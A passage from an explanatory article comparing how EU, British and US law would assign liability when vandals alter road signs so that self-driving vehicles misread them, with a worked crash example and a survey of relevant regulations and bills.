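In the United States, the outcome would depend mainly on state law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a company remains liable for harm from a stranger's crime if the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability for a theft by blaming the thief.

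Two disputes suggest how a court might approach an altered sign. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York rejected a claim over the death of a woman who took Tylenol, a painkiller, after somebody had put cyanide in the bottle. The packaging met federal standards for resisting tampering, and the court accepted that no package could defeat every determined criminal. In 2023, however, a federal judge in California allowed cities to continue suing Hyundai and Kia over a wave of car thefts. The companies had sold millions of cars without an engine immobiliser, and thieves had learned from online videos how to start them.

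The car thefts resemble cheap tampering because one trick worked on many vehicles and spread quickly once people had seen it. The judge ruled only that the claims could proceed, not that the companies were liable. Johnson & Johnson had used several protective seals, while Hyundai and Kia had left out a device that most of their competitors fitted as standard, and that difference would probably matter for stickers too. A robotaxi company that had checked its cameras against a map and tested its cars against published patterns would be in a stronger position than one that had done neither.

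American victims can also lose money because of how some states divide responsibility. Suppose a jury awards $2 million and decides that an unidentified vandal was 75% responsible and the company 25%. The victim collects $500,000 in a state where each party pays only its own share, but $2 million in a state that makes the company pay the whole award. The company's incentive to fix a flaw could therefore be four times as strong in the second state. States also differ on whether a jury should divide blame between a careless company and a deliberate wrongdoer at all.

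### One crash under three sets of rules

Somebody puts a printed pattern on a stop sign, and a robotaxi fails to recognise the sign. The company's map shows it, but the car drives into the junction anyway. It hits a cyclist, whose injuries cost 500,000 in the local currency, and a courier company's van. Repairs cost 15,000 for the van and 40,000 for the robotaxi. Police never find out who altered the sign.

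| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist? | The manufacturer, if the car was defective | The robotaxi's insurer | The operator or manufacturer, if a court finds it liable |
| What must the cyclist prove? | A defect that caused the injury, with help from the presumptions | That the car at least partly caused the accident | Usually negligence or a defect |
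| Does the vandal's role reduce the payment? | No | No | In some states |
| Who pays for the van? | Depends on national law, not the directive | The robotaxi's insurer, up to a limit | Whoever is liable to the cyclist |
| Who pays for the robotaxi? | Its owner, unless other insurance covers it | Its owner, unless other insurance covers it | Its owner, unless other insurance covers it |

The table assumes that the European vehicle went on the market after 8 December 2026 and that the British vehicle was on the government's list. The European cyclist might also claim from the robotaxi's compulsory motor insurance under national traffic law. The insurer could then take over the cyclist's claim against the manufacturer. The map strengthens the European and American claims, because the company had the information it needed to stop the car and the company's software did not act on it.

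The results are less certain if somebody puts up a false stop sign on a fast road and a motorcyclist runs into the back of the braking robotaxi. A European manufacturer could argue that obeying a stop sign isn't a defect. The British insurer might dispute that the car caused the accident. In all three places, the motorcyclist could lose some or all of their compensation because they were following too closely.

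### Duties before a vehicle goes on the road

Safety rules can require protection against tampering before anyone is hurt. They also affect later claims, because European courts presume a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) contains the legal text that most clearly describes an adversarial sign. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028.

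The date matters little for self-driving cars, because Article 15's requirements don't apply to them directly. Under the Act, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI in motor vehicles. Until it writes such rules, selling a car that misreads altered signs doesn't breach Article 15, and a victim can't use the article to establish a presumption of defect.

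UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, does apply to cars, and the EU has required all new ones to comply since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the threats to each type of vehicle and manage them throughout the vehicle's life. The regulation's list of example threats mostly covers networks, software updates and electronic parts. It includes using a magnet to mislead a sensor connected to the gearbox, but not altered signs.

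Manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats, so an official approving a car could reasonably ask about stickers. A manufacturer might reply that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting electrical and electronic components from cyber threats, and that a sticker leaves every component working properly. The wording therefore doesn't clearly require manufacturers to protect a car from a deceptive scene.

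Delivery robots may come under different rules. The *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* from cyberresilienceact.eu explains that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is likely to cover any product with digital elements unless a more specific law does, such as the law on motor vehicles. The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, though it is unclear whether a paper note that misleads a robot would count.

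In *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*, Britain's Department for Transport (2026) proposed ten principles for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. None mentions tampering, and the department plans to cover cybersecurity elsewhere. But the principles require the vehicle to obey road signs, respond to hazards and be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Such a driver would still recognise a stop sign with a small sticker on it, so a car that failed to do so would fall below the standard, though a missing sign could mislead a careful driver too.

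The department also suggests that the government could make authorisation conditional on companies keeping their vehicles up to date and sharing what they learn from incidents. That could help with a flaw that affects several manufacturers. The Law Commissions' 2022 report accepted that a self-driving vehicle need not cope with events as unlikely as a plane landing on the motorway, but companies would find it hard to argue that graffiti on a road sign is that unlikely.

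The US Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 5 February, would ban companies from selling a self-driving system without a safety case, which is a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. The company would have to give it to the federal road-safety regulator on request.

The safety case would include a plan for dealing with cyber attacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. A sticker is hard to class as any of these, just as it is hard to bring under anti-hacking law. But the company would also have to explain how the system obeys traffic law and how it detects and responds to objects and events it is likely to encounter. A regulator could use those requirements to ask about altered signs. Under the bill, a company that met the federal requirements could still face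 ordinary liability claims.

The law firm Covington (2026) still described the proposal as a bill at the end of June. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A UN body approved a global regulation on automated driving on 24 June with American support, but it has no legal force in the United States until the regulator writes its own rule.

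### Should makers answer for other people's crimes?

Manufacturers can point out that nobody expects the maker of an ordinary car to pay when a vandal removes a stop sign and a human driver crashes. They can also argue that engineering cannot stop every attack. If they had to pay for the harm from every attack, they might make their cars too cautious to be of much use, or delay putting them on the road. That delay could lead to more deaths if the cars are as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's figures suggest. Some respondents to British officials made a similar argument against requiring vehicles to be safer than a careful and competent driver.

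This argument works best when the manufacturer could do little to prevent the harm, as with a missing sign on an unmapped road. A city that left a damaged sign in place for months may deserve more of the blame than a company whose car passed it once. The argument is weaker when the whole fleet shares a flaw, because only the company can examine the software, see the fleet's records and send every car a repair. Neither the human driver in the comparison nor the injured cyclist can do any of this.

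The company can also spread the cost much more easily than the victim can. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, so compensation of $5 million for one terrible crash would have added about 33 cents to the cost of each. Insurance could spread the cost further.

Liability could discourage companies from fixing a flaw if they feared that the fix would amount to admitting it. The EU directive partly deals with this, since releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. American federal courts likewise generally don't allow a victim to use a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect. A company that learns about a dangerous pattern can therefore update its cars without ensuring that the last victim wins in court. If it leaves the cars as they are, its own test records may become the strongest evidence for anyone harmed later.
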